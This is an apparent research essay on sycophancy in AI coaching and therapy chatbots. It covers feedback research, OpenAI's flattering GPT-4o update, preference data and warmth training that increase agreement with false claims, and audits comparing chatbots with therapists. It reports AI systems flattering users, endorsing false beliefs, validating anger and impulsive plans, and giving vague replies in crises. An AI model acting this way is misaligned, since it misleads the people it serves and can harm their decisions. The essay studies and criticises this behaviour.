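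Many of the effects come from the same studies, so the evidence overlaps more than the totals suggest. The Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa) counts 131 studies and 12,652 participants behind the same average, or between four and five effects per study. The variation in effects is harder to dismiss, because sampling error couldn't account for it and several other meta-analyses have also found that the effects of feedback vary widely.

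Whether the feedback was positive or negative didn't explain the variation either. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone trying to make a chatbot less flattering, because it means that replacing praise with criticism won't by itself make the feedback more effective. Kluger and DeNisi explain the variation by where feedback directs people's attention. Feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and the gap between the current result and the goal. It helps less, or does harm, when it directs attention to the self. Someone who has just heard that they are brilliant, or hopeless, starts thinking about what kind of person they are instead of what to do next.

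Kluger and DeNisi associate large gains with a familiar task, information that helps the person learn, a clear goal, and feedback on how fast the person is improving. For the café user, "You're a natural entrepreneur" and "You're not cut out for this" would both fail because they are about the user. "Last week your plan had no figure for rent. Now it does, but it still leaves out equipment" would meet most of the conditions, and the user can act on both the good news and the bad. But deciding whether to resign is a much less familiar task than practising an exam question, so the theory may fit some of a coach's work better than the rest.

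### Inflated praise

Even praise for a piece of work can go wrong if it is too strong. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!*, call praise inflated when it contains a word that signals a very positive evaluation, such as "incredibly" or "perfect". They first asked 712 adults, mostly parents, to write what they would say to imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. When a child's description suggested low self-esteem, 33% of the praise was inflated, compared with 18% when it suggested high self-esteem. They then filmed 114 parents giving their own children maths exercises at home. The parents praised their children about six times in five minutes, and those whose children had lower self-esteem used more inflated praise.

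To test the effects of such praise, the researchers ran an experiment with 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum. Each child copied a Van Gogh painting and then received a note from a fictitious professional painter. Depending on the group, the note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful" or didn't evaluate it. The children then chose which figures to draw next from four pairs, each with an easy and a difficult version. An experimenter told them they might make many mistakes on the difficult ones but would learn a lot.

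Inflated praise had no effect overall, but compared with plain praise, it made children with low self-esteem choose fewer difficult figures and children with high self-esteem choose more. The researchers think that "incredibly" sets a standard, and that confident children want to show they can meet it again while insecure children avoid the risk of falling short.

The evidence for this famous result is limited. The statistical support is moderate (p = .012), and the harm was clear only in children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be about one child in ten, or about eight in each group. All the participants were children, and the outcome was which drawings they chose a few minutes later.

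The children rated the inflated note as no less sincere than the plain one, whatever their self-esteem. So a coach can't count on people to notice exaggeration and discount it. The adults' behaviour is also worrying, because they exaggerated most with the children whom exaggeration seemed to discourage. They were presumably trying to be kind, and a language model that learns from kind people's replies might also exaggerate most with users who sound unsure of themselves.

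Earlier research cited by Brummelman and colleagues suggests that the target of praise matters as well as its strength. Praising children's ability ("You're so smart!"), unlike praising their effort, can lead them to avoid challenges and give up after a failure. Praising them as people ("You're great!") can make them more ashamed when they fail, especially if their self-esteem is low. If the same holds for adults, "You're so brave" could harm the café user, who may have to decide in three months whether to close. Praise for the saving is safer, because the user will still deserve it if the café fails.

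### High standards and reassurance

People who receive criticism wonder why they are getting it. A teacher may intend critical comments as a sign of respect, while the student takes them as proof that the teacher thinks they are stupid. This doubt is greater when the student belongs to a group stereotyped as less able. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) studied this by giving Black and White undergraduates a White reviewer's detailed, largely negative comments on an essay. A Black student in that position can't easily tell whether the comments reflect the essay or the reviewer's prejudice.

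"Wise feedback" is meant to remove the doubt. The teacher gives the criticism in full and adds that they have high standards and believe the student can meet them. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) reports three randomised field experiments on restoring students' trust. In two of them, seventh-grade students (aged about 12 or 13) received critical comments on an essay from their own teacher, and some also received a message of this kind. In one experiment the message made students more likely to hand in a revision, and in the other it improved their final drafts. The effects were generally stronger among Black students than among White students.

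A follow-up reported much longer-lasting effects. SRCD, the Society for Research in Child Development, describes it as a pilot experiment with 88 seventh-graders whose only intervention was one handwritten note on a first draft. According to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, Black students who received the note had fewer discipline incidents the following year, and more of them were enrolled in college over five years later. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2017) offer a possible explanation. Students who experience bias may come to distrust their school, follow its rules less, receive more punishment and so trust it even less, and a well-timed sign of respect might stop this cycle early. But with so few students, only some of them Black, a handful of individuals could shift the college figures considerably, and it would be unwise to expect similar effects from a line in a chatbot's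 reply.

*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (Troy, Moua and Van Boekel, 2024) describes its experiment with 94 undergraduates as the first conceptual replication of the 2014 work, meaning a test of the same idea in a new setting rather than an exact repeat of the procedure. The paper concludes that strong relationships are central to how students engage with feedback. It would be hard for an AI coach to match the relationship a student has with a teacher who has known them for months and will read the next draft.

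The reassurance also raises a problem of honesty. The researchers chose at random which students got the message, regardless of ability. Given that way, "I know you can do this" can easily become flattery. It was defensible in the classroom because it was about the next step, improving an essay, and nearly any seventh-grader can do that with detailed comments like the ones the teacher had supplied.

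A coach can copy this if its reassurance is equally modest. It has no grounds to tell the café user that the business will succeed or that it has always believed in them. It could say: "I'm being picky about these numbers because you'd be living on the income. The plan still needs a rent figure and a realistic guess at how many customers you'd get on a wet Tuesday. You've already worked out your living costs, so you can do this part too." The last sentence would be flattery if the user hadn't mentioned working out their living costs.

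## Finding out whether a product is trained to validate

People who worry that a product "validates" its users usually mean that it endorses them. Suppose an AI coach tells the café user, "You can do this part too." The coach may be responding to something the user has already worked out, or it may say this to everyone because similar sentences scored well in training. Outsiders seldom see how a company trains its product, but they can ask five questions, listed roughly in the order a product is developed.

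1. Which base model does it use? A coaching app often inherits the habits of a model that another company trained, and those habits differ enormously. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models the same set of about 3,300 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.
2. What did the company tune it on? Therapy transcripts, replies written by coaches and ordinary chat logs teach different manners. A company that only added a prompt has tuned nothing, and the useful answer is then the text of the prompt.
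3. Which reward signals shaped it, and how much did each one count? Users' ratings and clinicians' judgements can pull in opposite directions, so a list without weights doesn't settle much.
4. What does the company optimise when it tests new versions on users? In an A/B test, some users get one version and some get another, and the company compares the results. If it keeps whichever version people rate higher or use more, a flattering version can win even if nothing in training rewarded flattery.
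5. What earns it money? This is the least direct evidence. A business model can give a company a reason to flatter its users, but doesn't show that the company acted on it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case, because the company published two accounts of what went wrong. The update had reached all users by 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Urging impulsive action is the most dangerous of these for someone about to resign with four months of savings.

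OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Among other things, they reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

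Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply to the café user 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 90% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

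OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't include a test of the model retrained without the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from that signal and how much from other factors, including changes to memory.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem for two reasons. The standard evaluations looked good because none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage. These were close to what the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on them.

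Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none named sycophancy. The company weighed this vague unease against favourable numbers and launched because the users who had tried the model liked it. It later said this was the wrong call. Two days after the rollout, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

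OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to let problems of this kind block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help, because a user who regrets resigning may be unhappy with the advice three months later, but it would still miss users who never connect the advice with what happened.

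### Whether people reward agreement

The GPT-4o case involved one update to one product, but researchers have also examined the data that companies use to teach models what people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed a collection from Anthropic in which people had picked the more helpful of two replies. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and tested which ones predicted the choice. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. All else equal, people also favoured truthful replies.

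For several years this was the standard explanation of sycophancy, but research at Meta by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests it is too simple. They separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in Anthropic's data and two other datasets. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the alternative. In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter.

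| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crdworkers imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people judged replies to their own messages and clearly preferred agreement when they were wrong about a moral question or another person. This matters for coaching because, of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is closest to a user pressing thumbs-up after complaining about a partner. The 23.4 figure may not be very precise, though, because the paper reports such figures whenever they rest on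 more than 100 examples.

Feedback on Claude points the same way. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) describes an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. However, few users leave feedback, and those who do aren't typical. The analysis also couldn't confirm that anyone was harmed.

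A company can avoid relying on users' ratings by having a second model score the replies, but this can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained one copy of a small Llama model on these rules and another on rules that favoured the opposite of supportiveness. The first copy gave unwarranted agreement about 6 percentage points more often than the second.

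Across 20 such values, the average gap was only 3 points, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce one. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. These results don't show that AI judges generally teach flattery, but when a company says it rewards supportiveness, it is still worth asking to see its definition of supportiveness.

### Models trained to be warm

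A company might train its chatbot on examples of friendly replies without using any ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of this kind of training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, and trained five models to imitate the results. Their instructions to GPT-4o, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to offer reassurance and use language "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings, while keeping all the facts unchanged. The training examples were therefore supposed to contain validation in the narrow sense and no new endorsement.

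The models became more likely to endorse false beliefs anyway. The researchers tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. In the paper's illustration, a warm model offers sympathy to a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, then tells them they are right.

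Extra training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test. A company that ran only those tests would probably not notice the change.

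Many coaching apps rely on prompts. Prompting a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, but one prompted model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

These experiments show that warmth brought agreement with it when nobody took care to prevent this, not that it has to. They used questions with known answers, and the researchers have only early evidence that the same thing happens with personal advice. All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more careful methods.

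### Ash

Slingshot AI launched its wellness companion Ash in July 2025. Its press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025), promised that Ash "will challenge you" and contrasted it with general-purpose assistants "designed to tell users what they want to hear". Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology* gives the most detailed description of how the company trained Ash. Nebius supplied the computing power and was advertising its services, so the description is promotional, but it answers the first three questions better than most marketing would.

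Slingshot calls Ash's model a foundation model for psychology, but Nebius says its largest version is built on Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The therapy data amount to about 1% of the data behind the base model, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist*. Ash therefore started with another model's behavior, though a little training late in the process can change that behavior considerably.

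Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* that Slingshot tuned the model on more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts. Slingshot's clinicians then taught the model, among other things, when to challenge someone and when to stay silent.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with three sources of reward. The most heavily weighted is a model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. Another uses users' behaviour, including their ratings and whether they return to the app. The third is a general-purpose model that compares replies. As in OpenAI's arrangement, the main signal may restrain flattery while the signal from users may encourage it. Clinicians can probably judge better than users when a reply should challenge the user, but Nebius doesn't give the exact weights, and GPT-4o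 went wrong when the balance between its signals shifted.

Rewarding Ash when people return doesn't necessarily contradict what Slingshot AI has told regulators, because a chatbot can end tonight's conversation and still earn a reward when the user comes back tomorrow. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, the company says it discourages extensive use by not supporting endless conversations, and one sample exchange shows Ash suggesting sleep to a user who wants to keep chatting at 3 a.m. Slingshot chose the samples itself, and none shows Ash questioning a user's account of a quarrel or a plan like the café.

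Hull and colleagues, two of whom work at Slingshot, tested Ash on ten prompts about delusions, hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, obsessive-compulsive disorder and mania, generating 100 replies to each. The model passed 87.7% of the time, and a separate safety filter caught all the failures. The test is relevant to crises, but it doesn't show whether Ash flatters healthy users when they're wrong.

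An outsider can download Qwen3 and compare it with Ash on the same messages, but has to take the transcripts, the clinicians' comparisons and the reward weights on trust.

### Purpose

Mark Manson has said more about why he built Purpose than about how. In *The Problem With AI Life Coaching*, he recalls that ChatGPT seemed only to validate him and reinforce his bad beliefs. He studied prompt engineering and evaluation systems, built AI agents and organised them into "councils". He told Observer that Purpose had "modified A.I.'s mission", that this wasn't hard, and that anyone with six months to develop an app could probably do something similar. This sounds more like prompting an existing model than training one, but that is a guess. He doesn't name a base model, training data or a reward signal in either account.

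Purpose's published results don't show whether the app is trained to validate its users. Manson told Observer that it detected every risk in 400 simulated conversations on VERA-MH, a mental health safety benchmark, but that again concerns crises. His co-founder Raj Singh says in TechRadar's *A lot of people cry using the app* that 41% of members call Purpose life-changing, but a flattering coach might get the same rating or a better one.

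Purpose also promises users privacy, telling them in *We're Reinventing Personal Growth*, "We don't even know what you're saying to us." If this is literally true, nobody at the company can read real conversations to find moments when the coach should have challenged the user. The company would have to rely on automated checks or its own test conversations.

Anyone can sign up for Purpose and see whether it challenges them, but a single challenge proves little because most chatbots will criticise a person who asks them to. Manson describes getting an AI to take apart his excuses in under two minutes, and advises readers to ask AI to challenge them. It is harder to build a coach that challenges the café user with four months of savings and supports the one with two years. Manson told Observer that Purpose should be "challenging the users actively" and forcing them to re-evaluate their preconceptions.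 A coach that did this to everyone would miss fewer warranted challenges but make more unwarranted ones.

### Workplace coaches and companion apps

The five questions apply to both Valence's workplace coach, Nadia, and the companion app Replika. Employers pay for Nadia, so heavy use by staff may persuade them to renew whether or not the advice is good. But a large employer, unlike an individual subscriber, can refuse to sign until it gets written answers about the base model, the reward signals and the measures used to decide which version staff receive.

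The question about reward signals is particularly important for Replika. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher write that Replika and Character.ai explicitly design their models for friendship and romantic intimacy. Both companies therefore probably emphasize warmth strongly, but this doesn't show how either scores a reply that disagrees with the user. To make a disclosure comparable to Ash's, Replika would have to name its base model and say whether ratings, return visits or expert judgements shape the training.

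Regulation gives companies little reason to disclose whether they train a product to validate its users. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* notes that AI therapy apps face no licensing requirements and no minimum safety standards. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that Illinois and Nevada prohibit using AI to provide therapy, but those bans don't help a customer find out how an AI coach was trained.

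Some companies point to their expert advisers instead. Slingshot has a clinical advisory board, and OpenAI consults a network of physicians. Georgetown Law notes that it isn't clear whether OpenAI's clinicians take part in training at all, or whether their advice would prevail if it conflicted with making money. Knowing who advises a company therefore doesn't tell you which responses its training rewards.

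### Whether engagement drives validation

Many critics think chatbots validate users for business reasons. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies design chatbots to keep people using them, and that validation by default helps do this. The researchers interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants valued the support but described dependency and one-sided validation. Some kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks, because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends.

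Interviews like these are good evidence of how people come to rely on a chatbot, but they can't show what a company rewarded in training, or why.

The usual reply is that flattery is bad for business because people stop trusting a product that praises everything. OpenAI did withdraw its update within days, and said that ChatGPT's personality affects how much people trust it. Purpose depends on customers who are tired of flattery. One of its reviewers on the App Store had complained to ChatGPT about a rough patch with a partner, and it told them how brave they were. They enjoyed this, but decided it was "not going to solve anything". (The review is one happy customer's opinion, and Purpose could hardly have written a better advertisement.)

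Loss of trust probably limits blatant flattery but is less likely to stop the mild kind. GPT-4o changed almost overnight, so users could compare it with the version they had used the week before. Someone whose coach has been slightly too agreeable from the first day has nothing to compare it with. The people in GPT-4o's A/B tests had liked the new version, and experiments have found that people often prefer sycophantic replies. People can also distrust a chatbot and still keep using it, as Vecchione's participants show.

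In explaining why products flatter people, I would give more weight to users' approval than to time spent. The argument from engagement goes too far if it implies that companies flatter people to keep them talking. OpenAI's account describes a failure to notice what the model was learning from users' approval, and usage was only one of the measures in its tests. Some companies also don't profit from long conversations. Purpose charges a flat subscription and says it shows no advertising, so a member who talks for hours costs more to serve than one who rarely opens the app and pays the same. Purpose does need members to renew, and flattery could help with that too.

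Slingshot would add that engagement can be good for people. Its users spent an average of nine hours with Ash, and those who used it more tended to have better results. But the study by Hull and colleagues had no control group, and people who were already feeling better may have been more willing to continue.

### From assistants to coaches

There is solid evidence that training general-purpose assistants on approval can produce sycophancy. It happened with GPT-4o, and both the preference data and the warmth experiments suggest ways it could happen again. But companies also train against sycophancy, as Anthropic does with Claude, and the lowest rates of unwarranted agreement in the Meta tests were close to zero. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that today's assistants are, on balance, trained to flatter.

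Almost everything we can say about how coaching products are trained is inference. The public accounts of Ash and Purpose don't show that either company trained its product to flatter, or that the promised challenge to users works. An AI coach probably starts with the tendencies of its base model, which tuning and prompts can make better or worse.

AI coaches also carry a particular risk because they are supposed to know the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so the figures may not carry over to real customers. But Manson told Observer that memory is the biggest hurdle for an AI coach, and every company in this market wants its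 product to remember more. Before buying one, it would be worth sending it the café message twice, once from a new account and once after a few weeks of conversation.

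## Comparing AI replies with those of trained therapists

Sending the café message to an AI coach shows only how the coach replies. To compare chatbots with skilled helpers, researchers give the same client messages to chatbots and trained therapists. Some researchers then count how often the replies contain questions, praise, advice and so on, while others ask experts or clients to rate the replies. Counts show how a chatbot's habits differ from a therapist's, but judgments of quality come from the ratings, and experts often disagree. A difference from therapists isn't automatically a fault, since coaches may have good reason to give more advice than therapists do.

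### Questions, affirmation and advice

For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two client scripts of five or six messages each. In one, the client's family disapproves of his girlfriend. In the other, the client describes depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies as if they were texting a real person, and seven chatbots received the same messages in May 2024. Two raters labelled the replies using a checklist of techniques from several schools of therapy. The table shows the average number of times each technique appeared across both scripts.

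| Technique | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching or explaining | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something positive about the client | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots asked about half as many questions as the therapists and made more than twice as many suggestions. They also affirmed clients nearly three times as often, though the evidence for that difference is weak (p = .045, with eight techniques tested).

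The chatbots also wrote more, averaging about 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. Per thousand words, they affirmed clients slightly less often than the therapists did (1.6 times against 2.0), and only reassurance was still more common in the chatbots' replies. The totals matter because a client reads the whole reply. But some of the apparent flattery may be due to the length of the replies, and a designer might reduce it by making them shorter.

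The therapists' comments are more informative about flattery than the counts. The chatbot Pi called it unfortunate that the client's girlfriend had reacted "with anger and threats" and told him he deserved someone who respected him. One therapist thought this was unfair to the girlfriend, since Pi knew so little about what had happened. Pi made the same mistake as a coach that tells the café user their partner is holding them back.

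Therapists also said they become much more directive when a client is in danger. The chatbots did roughly the opposite, telling one client what to do about his family but becoming vague when the other mentioned suicide. Only three of the seven gave a phone number to call.

### Ten therapeutic moves

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with therapists in much longer conversations. The researchers, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, divided what therapists do into ten "moves": asking for information, showing understanding, interpreting, challenging, explaining, teaching a skill, setting goals, planning actions, strengthening the client's motivation to change, and discussing how the therapy itself is going. One turn can contain several moves.

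Five licensed psychologists who hadn't helped design the scheme used it to label 868 therapist turns from 19 transcripts, mostly of cognitive and behavioural therapy. Their average agreement was 0.63, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on challenge was only 0.34 when the researchers included turns written by AI. A language model did the labelling for the main comparison, after it had agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

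The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra the transcript of a real session up to a certain point and had each model write the therapist's next turn. They also had the models lead whole sessions with a simulated client. The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each of five moves, averaged over the three models. The "with tools" column comes from another experiment, described below.

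| Move | Therapists | Models continuing real sessions | The same, with tools | Models leading their own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4% | 64.4% | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| Showing understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Teaching a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Explaining | 5.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Challenging | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

When the models continued real sessions, they asked too many questions by the therapists' standard and explained too little. In one session, a client said that their marriage had just ended and they felt very low and anxious. The therapist suggested starting with the depression. In 14 of their 16 replies at that point, the models only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce had happened. The models also continued exercises that a therapist had begun, but almost never started one themselves.

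The models challenged clients about as often as the therapists did, but the psychologists often disagreed about which turns were challenges. The count also doesn't show whether a model challenged the right belief, so a model could match the therapists' rate and still fail to question the one plan that needed it. The therapists challenged clients in only about one turn in 25, even though they used types of therapy known for disputing beliefs, so a coach that challenged its users in every message would be far more combative than they were.

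Baldo and colleagues tried to bring the models closer to the therapists by turning the moves into tools, functions a model can call while it prepares a reply. The model had to select at least one move before writing. This reduced the average gap between the models' and the therapists' rates from 7.8 percentage points to 4.2, while describing the same moves in the prompt reduced it only to 7.3. A required choice may affect replies more reliably than added instructions, though the researchers didn't test why the tools worked better.

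The tools helped some models much more than others. GPT's gap fell from 9.3 points to 2.2, but Claude's fell only from 9.5 to 7.5. When a model wrote four alternative replies, the chance that at least one matched the move the psychologists had identified in the therapist's turn rose from 55% to 63%. The tools could be useful to a company that can't retrain the model it rents. But the study measured how closely replies resembled those of therapists, not whether they helped clients, and explaining remained rare even with the tools.

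### Why the two studies disagree about questions

Scholich and colleagues found that chatbots asked too few questions, while Baldo and colleagues found that models asked too many. The findings also differ on explaining, which the chatbots did more than therapists in the first study and much less in the second.

The way the researchers counted doesn't explain the conflicting results. Scholich and colleagues counted questions over a whole exchange, whereas Baldo and colleagues calculated the share of turns that contained one. But the therapists' 6.6 requests in the first study came in 10 to 12 replies, so they asked something in roughly 60% of them, assuming they rarely asked twice in one reply. The chatbots did so in about 30%. The second study found nearly the reverse, with 27% for therapists and 64% for the models.

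The different tasks probably explain most of the difference between the therapists in the two studies. In the first study, the therapists were replying to a stranger who had just texted them, and they had nearly everything to find out. In the second, they were speaking, often well into a session. The labelling rules counted even a lone "okay" as showing understanding, and people often say "okay" in conversation, while a chatbot has little reason to type it.

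For the models, the instructions probably matter most. The chatbots in the first study could write replies of any length. Baldo and colleagues limited their models to two sentences and one action per turn, and told them, "A single question with no preamble is a valid turn." A model that followed these rules couldn't reflect and ask a question in the same turn, and had little room to explain anything. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the models asked far fewer questions under the same rules when they had the tools or led their own sessions. Newer models may also ask more questions. Giving the 2024 scripts to the 2026 models would be an easy way to test this, but nobody has done it.

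Asking questions when the answer could change the advice is therefore a better rule for coaches than always asking more, or fewer. "What exactly is your partner worried about?" could change what a coach says to the café user. But constant questioning can be a polite way to avoid disagreeing with someone. After six questions about how long the user has dreamed of owning a café, the coach is probably just putting off the warning about savings.

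### Preferring the reply but not the helper

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers judged AI replies more favourably than therapists'. The researchers took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer questions about mental health, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers, without telling them that AI had written some.

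The lay participants rated the AI answers higher on every scale, including how clear, respectful, and "encouraging and supportive" they were. The therapists generally did too, even on whether an answer was professionally acceptable, although the evidence from such a small group is weaker. Yet 76% of the lay participants said they would rather take their own mental health questions to a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend AI even for general information, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend it for the kind of advice a therapist gives in a session.

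These answers are consistent, because liking a piece of writing is different from deciding whom to rely on. The therapists often mentioned the risk of wrong or harmful advice, which a reader can't rule out from three good answers. The comparison may also have favoured AI. The therapists had written for a public forum, where the quality of answers varies, not for clients they knew. The AI answers were longer and more positive in tone, and either difference could have raised their ratings.

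None of the scales measured honesty, which is the biggest problem for judging flattery. The flattering café reply was clear, and readers could have given it top marks for being encouraging and supportive. The study does show that AI can sound at least as supportive as a professional to both lay people and therapists.

### Repairing a strained relationship

A coach that challenges people will sometimes annoy them, and then it has to repair the relationship without simply giving in. Therapists call a moment of strain in the working alliance a rupture. During a rupture, a client may complain or argue, or may withdraw by giving very short answers or agreeing just to avoid conflict.

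For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, based on a manual for identifying ruptures. They asked 22 clinicians and trainees to each name the type of rupture in seven conversations and describe how they would respond. The participants then rated repairs by ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking.

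All three models identified the broad type of rupture every time, while the experts matched the intended answer in 73% of cases. This isn't strong evidence that the models understood clients better, because their prompt contained the manual's definitions, and experts who already knew the manual's ideas did better than those who didn't. In one conversation, all seven experts chose the same type of rupture instead of the intended one, so the intended answer may have been wrong.

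The models' repairs averaged 2.99 out of 5, with no reliable overall difference between the three models. Several experts thought the repairs were a decent first step. The most common complaint was that the models acknowledged the problem and then rushed to a solution. Other complaints were that the models guessed at the client's feelings instead of asking, and that they sounded scripted.

The test was rather unfair to the models. They had to choose one strategy and reply in a single sentence, whereas the experts could describe several steps. The experts didn't rate any repairs written by therapists, so nobody knows whether a therapist's single sentence would have scored above 2.99. The experts also knew that AI had written the replies, and more of them viewed AI in counselling negatively than positively.

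The experts disagreed about validation. One called it the "big thing" the models did well, while another said that replies like "you're absolutely right" seemed a bit off. They also disagreed about sycophancy, which the paper defines as affirming a client's views, judgements or preferred course of action. One participant said "Sycophancy helps", while another said it "doesn't challenge thinking".

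Some of this disagreement was about words. The participant who defended sycophancy said "it's important to validate", which sounds more like a defence of acknowledging feelings than of endorsing plans. The same participant complained that the models validated feelings the client might not have. The rest was about timing. Several experts accepted agreement early on but wanted it to lead to something, such as a challenge or a return to the difficult subject. There may be no single right reply to a strained moment, so a designer who hires one expert to write the ideal answers will partly be copying that expert's taste.

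Suppose the café user snaps, "You sound just like my partner." The easiest repair is to drop the subject of savings, but that would be sycophantic. Gemini's most common strategy was to change the task, which it did in 11 of the 21 conversations. That is sensible when the task was wrong, but not when the client simply dislikes a true answer. A better repair might be to say, "I can see why that's annoying, and I may have pushed too fast. We can leave the savings for now, but I'd like to come back to them before you give notice. What did I get wrong?"

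### Expert audits and therapy characters

For *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) recruited eight people in mid-2023, including trainee psychotherapists, crisis line volunteers and social workers, to role-play clients with Wysa, a mental health chatbot, and Replika, a companion chatbot. The participants found the care generic and worried about harmful replies and about users becoming dependent. Their trust in both products was medium to low and did not differ significantly between the two, but eight people are far too few to show that a product built for mental health is no more trustworthy than a companion. The participants had at most five years' experience, and both products may have changed a great deal since.

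*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) audits four "therapists" and one "psychiatrist" on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. Hengesbach and Winters work for U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, which campaign for consumer protection. A researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant and their psychiatrist. The researcher exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character, making the conversations much longer than those in such audits usually are.

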